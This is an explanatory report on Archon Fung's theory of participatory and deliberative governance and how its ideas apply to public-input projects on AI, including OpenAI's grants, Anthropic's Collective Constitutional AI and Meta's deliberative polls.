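# Archon Fung on participatory and deliberative governance of AI

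## Fung's theory of participation before AI, 2001 to 2015

Archon Fung is a political scientist who studies how ordinary people can take part in public decisions between elections. He is a professor of citizenship and self-government at Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's public policy school, and directs its Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. He earned degrees in philosophy and physics and then a doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He co-founded Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects worldwide. Harvard Kennedy School lists his outside activities, which include a seat on the board of Common Cause, an American democratic reform group, and consulting work for Apple.

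Fung has produced little work directly on AI, mainly a 2023 essay, a 2026 chapter with three co-authors and a July 2026 broadcast. None of these contains a detailed plan for a citizens' assembly on AI, so anyone applying his thinking to the subject has to start from a theory he built for schools, police forces and city budgets.

Fung's theory combines two older ideas. Participatory democrats want citizens to share directly in decisions, not only elect the people who make them. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is better and fairer when people reach it by exchanging reasons. Fung asks the practical question of which institutions get people to do both, and for what purpose.

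### Empowered participatory governance

He worked out his first general answer with the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. In *Deepening Democracy*, Fung and Wright (2001) argued that the nineteenth-century combination of elected legislatures and expert bureaucracies no longer suited large and varied societies. They suspected that the problem lay in the design of these institutions, whereas many on the political right concluded that the state should do less. They examined five experiments that gave ordinary people a share of public power: neighbourhood councils for schools and policing in Chicago, a worker-training partnership in Milwaukee, local conservation plans under the US Endangered Species Act, the city budget of Porto Alegre in Brazil, and village government in two Indian states.

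The body of the article uses the name "empowered deliberative democracy" for the common model. The name that lasted, "empowered participatory governance", appears in the article's subtitle and in the title of their 2003 chapter, *Thinking about Empowered Participatory Governance*.

The model has three principles. People come together over a concrete problem, such as an unsafe street or a failing school. The people it affects work on it with the officials closest to it. They find a solution by deliberating, which means offering reasons that the others can accept. Deliberation can include heated conflict and end in a vote, but each person should vote for the most reasonable proposal, even if another would suit them better.

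Fung and Wright also identified three design features that seemed to sustain the principles. First, the state hands real decisions to local groups. Second, central offices still supervise those groups, distribute resources, spread good ideas and step in where a group fails. Third, the groups are part of government, so their members can take some power for granted rather than fight for it from outside. Fung and Wright offered these features as hypotheses and said that they are not sufficient.

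The most important background condition is a rough balance of power among the participants. People who can get their way by giving orders or walking out have little reason to listen. Power has to be equal enough that talking looks better than the alternatives. Lawmakers can create this balance on purpose, as when they let parents dismiss a school principal. It can also arise by accident. The Endangered Species Act threatened some landowners with such heavy costs that they preferred to negotiate with environmentalists. Unions and community organisations can also provide this balance by checking officials or factions that try to take over a process.

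### Forums that inform and forums that govern

In *Recipes for Public Spheres*, Fung (2003) tried to give the more detailed advice that someone who wants to build such an institution needs. He focuses on the minipublic, a deliberately organised and usually small group of citizens that discusses a public question. He took the term from the political theorist Robert Dahl and uses it more broadly than some other scholars do, so that it includes open neighbourhood meetings.

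The organiser faces eight choices:

- what the minipublic is for
- who takes part, and how they come to do so
- what subject they discuss
- how they discuss it
- how often they meet
- how much they personally have at stake
- whether their conclusions influence public decisions
- whether they later monitor what officials do

Open meetings tend to attract the wealthy and well educated. Organisers can correct for this by sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. A citizens' assembly is a minipublic chosen this way, whose members learn, deliberate and agree recommendations over several sessions. Organisers can also recruit harder in poor districts, or choose a subject that matters most to the people who normally stay away, which Fung calls a structural incentive.

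Some theorists prefer "cold" deliberation, in which participants have little to gain or lose and so keep an open mind. Fung prefers "hot" deliberation, because people with much at stake turn up, work harder and push for the result afterwards, though he says he knows of no evidence that settles the matter.

A forum's purpose determines the other design choices. The most modest type, the educative forum, only helps citizens form considered opinions. An advisory panel also passes those opinions to decision-makers. In a problem-solving collaboration, citizens and officials work together continuously on issues such as crime or pollution. In what Fung calls participatory democratic governance, citizens help set the policy agenda. An educative forum can meet once and disband, but a forum that governs has to meet repeatedly because its decisions need revision and its officials need monitoring.

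The deliberative poll is Fung's example of an educative forum. The political scientist James Fishkin invented this method, in which organisers survey a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material and discuss it. Fung credited the polls with representative groups, good discussion and consistent changes of opinion, but rated them low on power. Officials sometimes adopt a recommendation, but the design does not oblige them to, and he expected the polls to have little effect on the accountability of officials or the justice of policy. He also doubted that officials learn much from the polls, since on topics such as energy or economic policy citizens have little to add to expert knowledge beyond their own values.

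Fung does not think every minipublic should have power. If the participants have no rightful claim to decide, giving them authority amounts to private capture of the state, and if they deliberate badly, it makes decisions worse. He would empower a minipublic where officials escape accountability or where the group's job is to solve problems and govern. The philosopher Cristina Lafont is much more restrictive. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017), she argued that giving decision-making status to citizens' juries, deliberative polls or citizens' assemblies would reduce the democratic legitimacy of the whole political system. Her objection is strongest against small random samples, whose members other citizens did not choose and cannot remove, and weaker against meetings open to any resident.

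### The democracy cube

Three years later, in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, Fung (2006) reduced the eight choices to three questions: who takes part, how they communicate and decide, and how much authority they have. These are the three dimensions of his "democracy cube", in which he placed every way of making a public decision. His examples include Chicago's beat meetings, monthly gatherings of residents and police officers in each of the city's patrol areas, or beats.

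| Side of the cube | Steps | Beat meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part, from most exclusive to most inclusive | Expert administrators; elected representatives; professional stakeholders; lay stakeholders; randomly selected citizens; open meeting with targeted recruitment; open meeting of whoever comes; the public at large | Lay stakeholders |
| How they communicate and decide, from least to most intense | Listen as spectators; express preferences; develop preferences; aggregate and bargain; deliberate and negotiate; apply technical expertise | Deliberate and negotiate |
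| Authority, from least to most | Individual education; communicative influence; advice and consultation; co-governance; direct authority | Co-governance |

Professional stakeholders are usually paid representatives of organised interests. Lay stakeholders are unpaid citizens who care enough about an issue to spend many hours on it on behalf of neighbours who do not. "Communicative influence" means influencing officials through public opinion.

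Classifying the beat meetings takes some judgement because they are formally open to everyone, which would put them near the inclusive end. Fung counts the participants as lay stakeholders because in most beats a few residents do most of the work. These residents deliberate with the police about what to tackle and how, and the meetings count as co-governance because residents share control over the use of officers and other city services. An ordinary public hearing is classified very differently, since anyone may attend, most people listen, a few speak, and officials promise only to take note.

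Fung meant the cube to replace Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", whose eight rungs climb from manipulation to citizen control. He objected that the ladder measures how much influence people have but also treats more influence as better. In the cube, the right position depends on the problem participation is meant to fix. If officials have only misread the public, a representative and well-informed group can correct them without formal powers. If the system serves the privileged, advice is too weak, because those who benefit will typically ignore it.

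Porto Alegre is his example of that harder case. From 1989 the city moved decisions on capital spending from the council to open assemblies. Poor residents attended in disproportionate numbers because the agenda was sewers, paving and housing. Fung credits the change with raising the share of neighbourhoods with running water from 75 to 98 per cent. Giving poor people votes that counted was enough to achieve this, even if the assemblies were not especially deliberative.

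*Populating the Democracy Cube* (Newig, Brinkmann and Hille, 2023) describes researchers in many countries using the cube to assess how intense participation is.

### What happened in Chicago

Fung's most detailed study of a working system is his book *Empowered Participation* (2004), which combines city-wide data with six neighbourhood cases. *Accountable Autonomy* (Fung, 2001) had already described the design of the two Chicago reforms and recorded who attended.

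After a teachers' strike and years of complaints, Illinois passed a law in 1988 that gave each of some 540 Chicago schools an elected council of six parents, two other residents, two teachers and the principal. The councils hire and dismiss principals, approve budgets and write three-year improvement plans. The police reform reached the whole city in 1995. In each of 279 beats, residents and officers list local problems, pick two or three, agree who will do what, and check the results at later meetings.

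Under both reforms, neighbourhoods still received outside support and supervision, which is what Fung means by "accountable autonomy". A joint programme trained about 12,000 residents and several hundred officers in group problem-solving over two years. The school authorities put 109 schools on probation in 1996 because fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national reading norms.

Between 5,000 and 6,000 residents attended beat meetings in an average month. About 17 to 21 people came to each meeting, well under one per cent of the 4,000 to 6,000 adults living in each beat. Fung thought this was enough, because a group of that size can plan and act, while a crowd of fifty cannot easily hold a structured discussion.

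Poor neighbourhoods turned out at higher rates than rich ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in politics. When Fung compared beats, crime against persons was the only statistically significant predictor of attendance. In a medium-sized beat, forty more such crimes per 1,000 residents went with about four more people at a meeting. Crime gave residents a structural incentive to attend, though his model explained only a little over a quarter of the variation in attendance.

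The school figures are less encouraging. The number of candidates for council seats fell from 16,576 in 1989 to 7,117, or 1.3 per seat, in 1998, and the number of voters halved between 1989 and 1996. Parents also voted slightly less in schools with more low-income pupils. Within each neighbourhood, better-off residents participated more in both reforms. Of the council members who answered a survey in 1995 and 1996, 31 per cent had a university degree, compared with 19 per cent of Chicago's adults.

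The clearest results concern drug houses. Dozens of beat groups separately developed the same method of pressing the landlord to act and, if he refused, building a case for the housing court. City officials noticed, and in 1996 the city tightened its law on nuisance properties and began sending lawyers to beat meetings to help. The local method thus led to a citywide rule change, much as the model predicts.

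A school that Fung calls Central Elementary is an example of the centre repairing a local failure. Old feuds had paralysed its council, water damage had made three classrooms unusable, and only 14.6 per cent of pupils met the national reading norm. Probation brought in an outside team, which made recommendations but gave no orders. Within six months the council had agreed a plan and voted unanimously to keep a principal it had been fighting over. Its members had learned to work together, but the case does not establish whether the pupils learned more.

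Fung acknowledged that some councils and beats sank into conflict or did nothing. He also reported that the city took training away from the community organisation that had run it successfully, and that neither department found a systematic way to spread good practice or set up a formal channel for complaints about local breakdowns. Nobody had examined all the beats and schools for domination by officials or better-off residents. According to the library description of the 2004 book, the meetings led to safer streets and surprising improvements in schools, but in the 2001 article Fung treats it as a very open question whether the reforms work better than conventional ones. I think the evidence on attendance is much stronger than the evidence on crime and learning.

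### The limits Fung listed in 2015

By the time Fung returned to the subject in *Putting the Public Back into Governance* (2015), participation had spread widely. Participatory budgeting alone had grown from one city to roughly 1,500 cases. But the conventional public hearing was still the dominant form, and Fung judged the effect of participation on legitimacy unclear.

The citizens' assembly of British Columbia illustrates the difficulty of carrying careful deliberation in a small group over to the wider public. In 2004, 160 randomly chosen residents of the Canadian province spent months studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. Their proposal went to a referendum rather than to politicians, who had an obvious interest in the rules of their own elections. In 2005 it won 57.7 per cent of the vote, just short of the 60 per cent it needed, and four years later a clear majority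 rejected it. In Ontario, another Canadian province, a similar assembly backed reform by 94 votes to 8, but 63 per cent of the province's voters then rejected it.

Justice was even harder to achieve. Fung observed that as participatory budgeting spread, most new adopters left out the formula that had directed Porto Alegre's money towards poor districts. They designed their projects to promote civic education or public trust instead. He regards this as more a political problem than a design problem, since the people with the authority to start such projects seldom do so to redistribute anything.

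He then named three general obstacles. One is that leadership is unsystematic. A project tends to begin when a community group, a funder and a politician happen to want the same thing, and it weakens when one of them moves on. Another is that people have no shared understanding of what direct participation is for. Everyone knows why citizens vote, but advocates of a minipublic must explain and justify the idea each time.

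The last obstacle is triviality, which Fung calls the park bench problem. A city that lets residents choose the colour of its benches has increased participation, but to no purpose. Organisers can also make participation trivial by narrowing the agenda, giving the process almost no money or authority, or ignoring its results. Participants end up disillusioned. Worse, in Fung's view, people who have seen only trivial exercises may conclude that participation is trivial by nature.

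## Fung's 2023 warning and OpenAI's grants for public input, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Fung and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, published an essay about AI in election campaigns, which *Scientific American* carried under the title *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. They imagined a system called Clogger, which a campaign buys solely to maximise its candidate's chance of winning. Clogger writes different messages for each voter, learns by trial and error which ones change votes, and adapts to each person's replies. Its messages need not be true or mention politics. It might, for example, send an opponent's supporters large amounts of sports news.

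The other party would feel compelled to use a similar machine, and the more effective machine would decide the result. Fung and Lessig argued that such an election would no longer be democratic, even with the usual speeches, votes and counts, because the voters would not have chosen freely. The winner's policies might have little to do with why people voted, and the winner might keep following the machine's advice to win again.

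Fung and Lessig did not expect campaigns to give up such a tool voluntarily. They recommended stronger privacy protection, to keep personal data from the machine, and regulation or even a ban by election commissions. A smaller step, less open to challenge under US free-speech law, would be to require campaigns to disclose when a machine had written a message. The essay does not propose a citizens' assembly.

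Fung's 2023 warning opens with a US senator's question to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 16 May 2023 about whether language models could steer voters. Nine days after that question, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, invited outsiders to design ways for the public to help set the rules for such models.

### The call for proposals

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's non-profit organisation offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. It defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and transparently decide on an outcome.

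OpenAI promised less than this definition requires. It said that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and that the specific answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them. It also limited the grants to questions about how its models should behave, because it could then test a modified model against the original. Applicants could ask, for instance, when an assistant should give medical advice or offer emotional support, or whom an image generator should show when a user asks for "a CEO". OpenAI acknowledged that the public could also deliberate about the economic effects of AI and the distribution of its benefits, but left those questions out of the programme.

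Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its report and code by 20 October 2023, about three months after OpenAI planned to select the winners. OpenAI preferred methods that work online with large numbers of people, and accepted that these might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

OpenAI's results post, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reported nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Neither post lists Fung in its credits.

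### Guidelines that every group can accept

Several of the programme's best-known figures come from a project called Collective Dialogues. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information, following the same five steps for each topic.

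The team began by recruiting 250 to 300 Americans, who read background material online, answered open questions in writing and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so software used each person's votes to estimate how they would have voted on the rest. The team then scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least. An answer that 90 per cent of Democrats but only 40 per cent of Republicans accepted would score no more than 40.

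In the second step, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, from which the organisers picked 7 to 15. Experts then revised the draft. Doctors, for example, suggested telling the AI which medical sources to trust most, so the team added a ranking that runs from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the new version. Finally, about 1,000 others read the finished policy and arguments for and against it, then voted. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

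The table gives the percentage of participants in the final vote who supported each policy and the percentage who supported its clause on regular updating.

| Policy | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Updating clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Wars and conflicts | 81 | 85 | 79 | 77 | 92 |
| Vaccine information | 78 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 88 |

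OpenAI summarised the party results as "over 72%" support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, although the two lowest figures are 72 per cent. These figures measure approval of a finished policy among people who had just read about it. Participants did not choose between rival policies, and the scoring method had favoured ideas that no group strongly opposed. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that their process does not directly handle questions that must be decided even though no consensus exists.

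OpenAI's figure of 85 per cent is the average of the last column. Each of these clauses calls for regular updates as knowledge and AI advance. People who disagree about the rest of a policy can easily accept such a clause, so the figure is weak evidence that participants agreed on substance. It does suggest that they did not want one consultation to settle the matter for good.

The participants were also unusually optimistic about AI. In the medical sample, 31 per cent were more excited than concerned about it, compared with 10 per cent in a national Pew Research Center survey. This affected the result, because 87 per cent of the excited participants supported the medical policy and only 54 per cent of the concerned ones did. Konya and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, true support could be 10 per cent lower, which would leave about two-thirds of Americans in favour of the medical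 policy.

### Five statements instead of one policy

A method that looks for common ground can leave out views that many people hold. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve the range of opinion. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to a user's tastes and used a language model to distil the written answers into five statements.

Their test of fairness is proportional, so with 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. The list fails the test if at least 20 people would all rate the same possible statement eight out of ten or higher, but each of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates below eight. The same rule applies to any other group of that size and any other rating.

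Requiring each statement to represent an equal number of people prevents a small faction from taking up too much of the list. In one of their examples, a list of three statements has to represent three people, two of whom agree with each other. An older standard would allow one statement for the pair and two for the remaining person, but the new standard does not.

The language model predicts how much a person would agree with a statement they have never seen, and it writes new statements that a given group would like. Fish and colleagues proved that their procedure meets the fairness test if the model does both tasks perfectly, then ran experiments to see how well a real model does them.

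The team showed the five statements to 100 new people. Of these, 75 said one of the statements captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly", which gives the 93 per cent the team reported. This figure measures whether people recognise their own view in the list. The statements covered concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness, and a company that receives them still has to decide which view to follow when these conflict.

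Many of the ten teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI gave no figure for the size of these shifts, and some may reflect careless answers more than real changes of mind. OpenAI concluded that a good process should look for deeper values that change slowly, and should also be repeated often enough to detect changes in views. Twenty years earlier, Fung had similarly argued that a forum that governs should meet repeatedly because its decisions need revision.

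### From the grants to the Model Spec

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape the company's models. The work later focused on the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings. A separate AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, which the participants themselves did not review.

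About 80 per cent of the time, the participants preferred the same replies as that model, which was interpreting the Model Spec. This figure does not measure approval of the Model Spec itself, and OpenAI warned that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

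Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had reasons to look beyond the rankings. For instance, a person who judges one reply at a time cannot see whether a permissive rule would allow political manipulation on a large scale. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it listed the legitimacy of such a heavily automated process among its concerns.

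The 2025 exercise did not meet OpenAI's 2023 definition of a democratic process. Participants worked alone, so they did not deliberate or decide the outcome. In this respect it was a step back from Collective Dialogues, whose participants at least read one another's answers and voted on a finished text.

A team that included some of the same researchers later published the participants' reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 requests. Some criteria were drafted in advance, and participants wrote the others. The full set preserves conflicting opinions. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible and highly rated criteria for each request, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample. In a follow-up study, people preferred the reply that scored higher on these criteria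 a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. Anyone at the company may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The post describes no formal role for the public in that approval.

### Anthropic's public constitution

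Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used public opinion more directly to train a model. Its method, Constitutional AI, teaches a model to follow a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write such a list. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers then removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements.

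They then sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions, and multiplied each statement's approval rate in one group by its rate in the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to qualify, which it could reach with 85 per cent approval in both groups. If everyone in one group approved but only half of the other did, the statement would score 0.5 and fail.

About half the concepts in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. None of these tests directly measured whether the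 model followed the public's principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly answers this objection, because the larger group cannot adopt a principle on its own. But it protects only the two groups the software identified, and a small minority spread across both could still lose every vote. The researchers also left out people who had never heard of generative AI. They discarded some demands, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because this training method could not produce the behaviour.

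### How much power the public received

Fung's democracy cube helps to separate what these projects did well from what they left out, though the assessment here is this report's and not Fung's. The cube's first dimension is who takes part. Most of the projects described here come close to random selection, although their organisers recruited people online and balanced the samples afterwards. The second is how people communicate and decide. Collective Dialogues helped participants develop their preferences, while participants in the Model Spec exercise mainly expressed theirs. The third is authority. OpenAI's programme reaches "advice and consultation" at most, because the company chose the questions and kept the final decision.

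That gap exposes companies to the charge of participation-washing, which means using public consultation to make a decision look legitimate without letting the public affect it. OpenAI named this danger in its 2023 call as one way a democratic process can fail. It also described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation of AI.

This answers the worry that a company might offer consultation in place of law, but not the narrower question of whether the participants changed anything, on which the evidence is mixed. OpenAI said openly that the 2023 results would not bind it, and in 2025 it adopted some of the changes that came out of the public's rankings, so the simplest form of the charge does not hold. But the company alone decided which changes to accept, and participants had no way to challenge its choices. The subjects were more important than the park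 benches in Fung's example of trivial participation, but the agenda excluded whether to release a model and who should profit from it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to consult the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratic processes can cost a company much less than complying with regulation after the fact or losing the public's trust. They present this as a reason for companies to share power, but a critic could treat it as a reason to check how much power a company has shared.

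Their Democracy Levels framework offers a way to check. It has six levels, modelled partly on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- **L0:** The company decides alone.
- **L1:** A democratic process informs the company, which chooses the question and interprets the answer as it wishes.
- **L2:** The process produces a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance.
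- **L3:** The decision is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, such as the planned release of a new model.
- **L5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes, under a system of checks and balances.

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1. Anthropic used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released, but it had not committed in advance to criteria for accepting or rejecting the results. Such a commitment could have raised the project to L2. They do not assign a level to OpenAI's programme. By their definitions, the 2025 exercise fits L1, while the 2023 grants fall somewhere between L0 and L1 because OpenAI had not promised to use the answers.

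A higher level is not always better in this framework. If the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process may commit a company to a bad decision, so Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, the company's ability to bind itself and the public's trust. Fung similarly objected to the idea that more citizen power is always better. Ovadya and colleagues are not detached observers, however, because Ovadya and Konya both worked on Collective Dialogues and two of their co-authors worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

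A company can bind itself when it wants to, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The board makes binding decisions about individual posts, and Ovadya and colleagues rate these at L4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but remain at L1 because they only inform the company's decisions.

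## Deliberative polls on AI and what they changed, 2022 to 2026

Meta's Community Forums are deliberative polls, a method that Fung in 2003 rated highly for discussion and low for power. Since 2022, researchers at Stanford University have helped run several such polls on AI for a Norwegian research project, Meta and a group of companies. Participants in these polls talk to one another, unlike the people who ranked chatbot replies for OpenAI.

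### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers survey a sample of the population and invite some respondents to deliberate. Those who accept receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check the briefing for balance. The participants discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. At the end, every participant privately answers the survey again. The result is a set of opinions from before and after the deliberation, not a joint recommendation.

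Opinions can also change because of the news, or because people think harder about a question the second time they see it. Many polls therefore have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but do not discuss the subject. The organisers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change and treat the difference as the effect of taking part.

Stanford's online platform does most of the moderating in these polls. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda.

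### Norway's poll on AI in government

The earliest of these polls took place in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked Norwegians about the possible use of AI to decide where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole.

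The researchers drew about 24,000 people at random from the national population register and recruited 207 of them. AI was the topic for 118 participants, while the other 89 discussed carbon capture and served as the control group. The table gives average support for each use, from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), as reported in the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

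| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Compared with the control group, the AI group's support rose by roughly 0.8 to 1 point for each use. On parole, the average moved from mild opposition to mild support. The control group attended the same kind of five-hour online event, so attending one cannot explain the difference. The design does not separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts.

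Fewer than one in a hundred of the people randomly drawn took part, so the participants were not a perfect cross-section. Of those who took part, 61 per cent had higher education, compared with 37 per cent of everyone drawn. The researchers reweighted the results by age, gender and county and found almost no difference, but this does not correct for education.

Arnesen and colleagues linked the growing support to growing knowledge. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* reports that, in a separate survey, Norwegian public administrators were more favourable than citizens to using AI to settle refugees. The poll thus moved citizens towards the opinion of the people who would run such systems. The citizens may have learned what the administrators already knew, or they may have found the briefing's case for AI more persuasive than its warnings, and the averages fit both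 explanations.

The researchers chose the three uses, and the Research Council of Norway paid for the project. No public body had promised to act on the answers. In *Enhancing public sector AI*, a policy brief on the poll, Arnesen urged the authorities to involve citizens in decisions about AI but did not name any decision the poll had changed.

### Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots

Meta's first forum on generative AI was much larger. In it, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, over a weekend in October 2023. Meta chose the countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, ran the poll with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. An advisory committee vetted the briefing.

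Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, called the participants highly representative of the four populations, but the recruitment gives reason for caution. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels, which people join by choice. Only a third of those interviewed were interested in taking part, and about 9 per cent eventually did. Weighting corrected the samples for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not for an interest in technology. Comparing participants with the control group cannot reveal this bias either, because the control group also came from the interested third.

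Some of the opinion changes suggest that participants weighed practical drawbacks. Before the discussions, 34 per cent of the American participants wanted a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine in every reply. Afterwards only 19 per cent did, and more people preferred occasional reminders or a single notice at registration. The countries diverged on other questions. Support for human-like chatbots rose from 38 to 54 per cent in Spain but changed little elsewhere.

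### One change of opinion in numbers

One proposal would have let chatbots use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling that person. Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The last column gives the participants' change minus the control group's.

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Control before | Control after | Difference |
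|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | 5.75 | 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | 4.43 | 3.98 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | 5.07 | 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | 5.14 | 4.77 | −0.60 |

Support fell by 0.97 points among the American participants and by 0.37 points in the control group, which did not deliberate, so the estimated effect of the forum was a drop of 0.60 points.

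The change looks larger in percentages. Support for the proposal among the American participants fell from 44 to 34 per cent, while opposition rose from 36 to 52 per cent. The share who answered "do not know" also fell, from 10 to 4 per cent, so some of the new opponents may have been forming a first opinion rather than changing their minds.

With 36 proposals compared in each country, chance alone would produce about two statistically significant differences by the usual test. The United States had four. This result is more credible than most because it passed a stricter test and opinion moved in the same direction in all four countries, although the German difference was not statistically significant.

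Another weakness of the comparison is that the two groups may have differed in motivation by the end. About 41 per cent of the invited Americans attended, while 61 per cent of the control group completed the second survey. Two surveys also cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

Still, a company can act on the answer. The participants did not object to the use of past conversations as such. When the proposal required the chatbot's maker to inform users and let them see and delete their history, American support rose from 67 to 78 per cent.

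### What Meta did with the answers

Meta did not have to follow this preference. Its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (April 2024) said only that its teams were reviewing the findings, which could help them plan future work.

A second AI forum, held in October 2024 with 887 participants in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that people supported agents that remember earlier conversations if users know about it and have control. Meta presented this as support for its plans for more personalised AI. The finding is compatible with those plans, but the conditions matter as much as the approval, and Meta's summary does not name any product that the company changed to meet them.

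The organisers responded to criticism of the programme itself. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they promised that Meta would publish more about how it uses the results and that Stanford would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain what happened to their input.

Meta's overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, gives one example of a forum changing a product, though that forum was about bullying in virtual reality, not AI. Afterward, Meta added "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to the options for people who build public spaces on its Horizon platform. Meta also says that results may influence several decisions over a long period, which makes their effect hard for outsiders to trace.

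### Several companies, one poll

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing, and some answered participants' questions.

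Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. Stanford and Meta's summaries give no before-and-after figures for these findings, so readers cannot tell from them how much the discussion changed participants' views.

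The forum's agenda followed the companies' needs. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* that the project would gather feedback on questions the industry was considering as it developed agents. Cohere's chief AI officer responded that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. Neither Stanford's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names a product change or a commitment by any company to make one. A joint forum could make it easier for companies to adopt a costly safeguard together, since none would lose customers to a rival that lacked it, but they would have to agree on the safeguard.

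The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had also run a poll on legislation a month earlier. In that poll, reported in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals taken from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in employment and housing.

### How the polls differ from Chicago

Fung's democracy cube can be used to compare the polls with Chicago's beat meetings, though he has not made this comparison. The polls are more representative, at least in principle, because they select participants instead of relying on whoever comes, as beat meetings do. This is an advantage for a product with users in many countries, since an open meeting would probably attract enthusiasts and opponents.

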